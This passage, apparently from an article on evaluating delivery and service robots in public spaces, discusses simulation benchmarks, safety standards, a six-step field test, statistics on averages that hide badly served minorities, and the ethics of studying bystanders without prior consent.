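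Distance therefore seems to matter most when the gap is very small. In the narrow passage, both distant controllers reached the goal in only one run out of five. One of them kept stopping in the turn just as the pedestrian appeared, so it kept its distance but got in the way. These patterns are tentative because five runs is a small sample and the 30 participants were mostly men, all aged 20 to 40. The participants also rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight, not their own comfort. In the Michigan hallway trials, people walked more smoothly but did not report less discomfort, which is another reason to ask people about their comfort rather than infer it from how they move.

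Tests with simulated crowds measure people's feelings even less directly. Eight of the nine benchmarks that Francis and colleagues reviewed run in simulation. One of them, SocNavBench, replays recorded pedestrians, who cannot respond to the robot. Another, HuNavSim, simulates people who are curious, surprised or fearful, but a fearful person backs away only because a programmer chose that reaction. The social force model, which controls many simulated pedestrians, can also score how much a robot disturbs them. In the animation study, this score did not correlate strongly with any of the ratings.

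Simulation can also be misleading about whether a robot will work at all. The *RESONATE* researchers had hoped to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those trained with social costs performed poorly in the real world. Simulation is good for finding robots that would hit people before they are tested around real people. A robot that passes is ready for a trial with volunteers, but passing is far from proof that passers-by will like it.

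Complaints and field observation can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Chicago's residents reported blocked crossings that a measure of passing distance would have missed, but their 350 reports came from an unknown number of encounters. Observers can count encounters, and they can see things a worker may never report, such as moving a trolley three times. The counts become much easier to interpret if observers also ask a few of the people they watched how they felt.

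### What safety standards test

Current safety standards deal mainly with contact and collision, so a safety certificate doesn't settle whether a robot serves bystanders. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers robots that serve, physically assist or carry people. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that this standard lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

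Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final approval stage by June 2026. It extends to commercial robots and bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. ISO's 2024 draft also has clauses on mental stress and on whether people are aware of a robot, but the example evaluation methods in its annexes are for braking distance and for robots that board lifts. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a similar objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of human-robot collaboration.

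In shops, banks and restaurants, a manufacturer may use UL 3300 instead. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, a robot that meets it must not endanger people or surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The standard also provides for "vulnerable persons", which UL Standards & Engagement's *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes as people at greater risk of harm. This could lead manufacturers to consider wheelchair users and blind pedestrians early on. But a robot that always stops 20 cm short of a wheelchair might meet the standard and still be unpleasant to encounter.

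### A test in six steps

The existing instruments could be combined into a more demanding test. Suppose a company says that its robot has learned to respect people in an office building. The building manager could check this as follows:

1. Before the robot arrives, count the people who use its route and a similar route nearby, and write down which results would count as failure.
2. Have the robot predict how comfortable people are as it passes them, then ask a random sample. Nobody in the sample should have contributed to its training data.
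3. On randomly chosen days, run a simple, cautious robot on the same route.
4. Report the ratings of the worst-served group as well as the average.
5. Repeat the test after several weeks, with regular passers-by and with newcomers.
6. Count the people who have changed route or stopped coming.

The predictions have to do better than assuming that everyone is comfortable, which the composite rule from the corridor trials barely did. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to this. Suppose 40 of 200 people are uncomfortable. Assuming that everyone is comfortable is right 80 per cent of the time but misses all 40. A system that detects 30 of them, but also flags 40 comfortable people, is right only 75 per cent of the time. It may still be the better choice, because slowing down unnecessarily for 40 people adds only a few minutes.

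Comparing the learned robot with the cautious one shows whether the learning was worthwhile. Francis and colleagues recommend including a crude baseline, such as a robot that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. A fairer baseline would move slowly, keep to one wall and start slowing down well before it reached anyone. It should not freeze, as the controller in the narrow passage did. Simple controllers can also be hard to beat on reliability. In *RESONATE*, the only controller to reach its goal in all 40 runs was a long-established planner that penalizes routes through a zone around each person, though people often gave it mediocre ratings. If the learned robot does no better than the cautious one on people's ratings and delays, the manager should choose the cautious one, because it doesn't require collecting data about anyone's reactions.

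### People whom an average hides

Suppose 1,000 people rate the learned robot from 1 to 5. If 950 of them average 4.3 and the other 50 average 1.5, the overall average is

(950 × 4.3 + 50 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 4.16.

A robot that everyone rated at 4.1 would have a lower average, although it served nobody badly. If the 50 include most of the building's wheelchair users, a manager who chose the robot with the higher average would choose the one that serves them badly. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of results alongside the average, which would at least reveal a cluster of very low ratings.

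A random sample of 30 people has a 21 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the people in the building (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). Researchers therefore need to recruit extra people from groups they expect to have difficulty, such as people who are blind or walk with a stick. They should name these groups in advance, because anyone who compares 20 groups afterwards will probably find one that, by chance, looks badly served. Reporting the lowest tenth of all ratings also helps, since the people who mind the robot most may have no visible characteristic in common.

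Detecting rare but serious problems takes far more encounters. Suppose observers watch 300 encounters and receive no serious complaints. If the true rate were 1 per cent, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of receiving none (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 1 per cent. A robot that passes 500 people a day could still be causing five serious complaints daily. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent, the observers would need about 3,000 encounters without a serious complaint.

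Even the 1 per cent figure may be too low. If the 300 encounters involved 30 people who each passed the robot ten times, and each person either always minded or never did, the effective sample is 30, and nearly 10 per cent of people could have a serious objection without any of them being in the sample. The calculation also assumes that everyone with a serious complaint reports it. If only one in ten does, a complaint rate of 1 per cent would mean that 10 per cent of encounters had gone badly.

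### After the robot has been there for weeks

People adapt their behavior as they get to know a robot. Some of the researchers at the 2022 symposium had seen robots collide with visitors after a good record around the development team. Francis and colleagues explain that the team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way. A company that tested its robot only on its own staff could likewise overestimate the robot's skill, because the staff might be preventing the collisions.

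Testing newcomers in every round helps to separate improvements in the robot from changes in the people who pass it regularly. If regular passers-by raise their average rating from 3.8 to 4.3 over six weeks and newcomers still give 3.8, the regulars have probably adapted to the robot or given up objecting. If newcomers' ratings also rise, the robot has more likely improved. The researchers should also follow up with the people they interviewed in the first week, including those who no longer use the corridor.

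The robot's own records won't include those people, so the manager needs counts from before it arrived. Suppose daily use of the corridor falls from 1,000 people to 930, while use of a similar corridor without a robot falls from 1,000 to 980. Without the robot, about 980 people would probably have used its corridor, so about 50 are missing. If they are the 50 who rated it 1.5, their absence is enough to raise the average from 4.16 to 4.3. Building work or a moved coffee machine could also explain the fall. Interviews on the stairs and in the other corridor would help the manager find out why people changed route, and a separate count of wheelchair users would show whether they had stopped coming.

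### Studying bystanders without signing them up

Francis and colleagues advise researchers to respect people's privacy, needs, time and informed consent. A consent form works well in a laboratory, but in a corridor it would change what researchers are trying to measure, because someone who has just read about a robot and signed a form no longer meets it by chance. People who dislike the robot may also be the most likely to refuse, which would remove them from the results.

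Part of the test needs no personal information. An observer with a tally counter, or a ceiling sensor that stores only totals, can count how many people use a route. Notices at the entrances could explain the trial, give a contact and show an alternative route. The notices would change people's behaviour a little, but much less than a conversation and a signature before each encounter would.

Researchers can ask bystanders about their comfort after the encounter. They might approach every twentieth person who has passed the robot, whether or not that person seemed to react, explain the study in a sentence and ask two questions. The person was a bystander until then and becomes a participant only by choosing to answer. The researchers would have to count refusals. If they approach 200 people and 120 answer, including 12 who were uncomfortable, the rate among those who answered is 10 per cent.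 The rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if nobody who refused was uncomfortable, to 46 per cent, if everyone who refused was.

Asking people afterwards gives them control over their answers, but by then they have already met the robot. Researchers should therefore limit public trials to behaviour that volunteers have already found acceptable. To study how people react when a robot heads straight for them, researchers should recruit people who have agreed to that, unlike the office workers recorded for HuRoN.

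In the United States, an ethics board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and meets certain other conditions. Counting pedestrians would often qualify, but filming their faces to train a commercial product would be much harder to justify. A company testing its own robot may not need an ethics board's approval at all. Francis and colleagues suggest an early privacy review for industry studies, but this covers legal concerns, not whether people want the robot there. A panel of people who use the building, including disabled people, could examine the plan and have the power to stop the trial. The panel could not consent for everyone who walks past, but it would give them someone outside the company to complain to.
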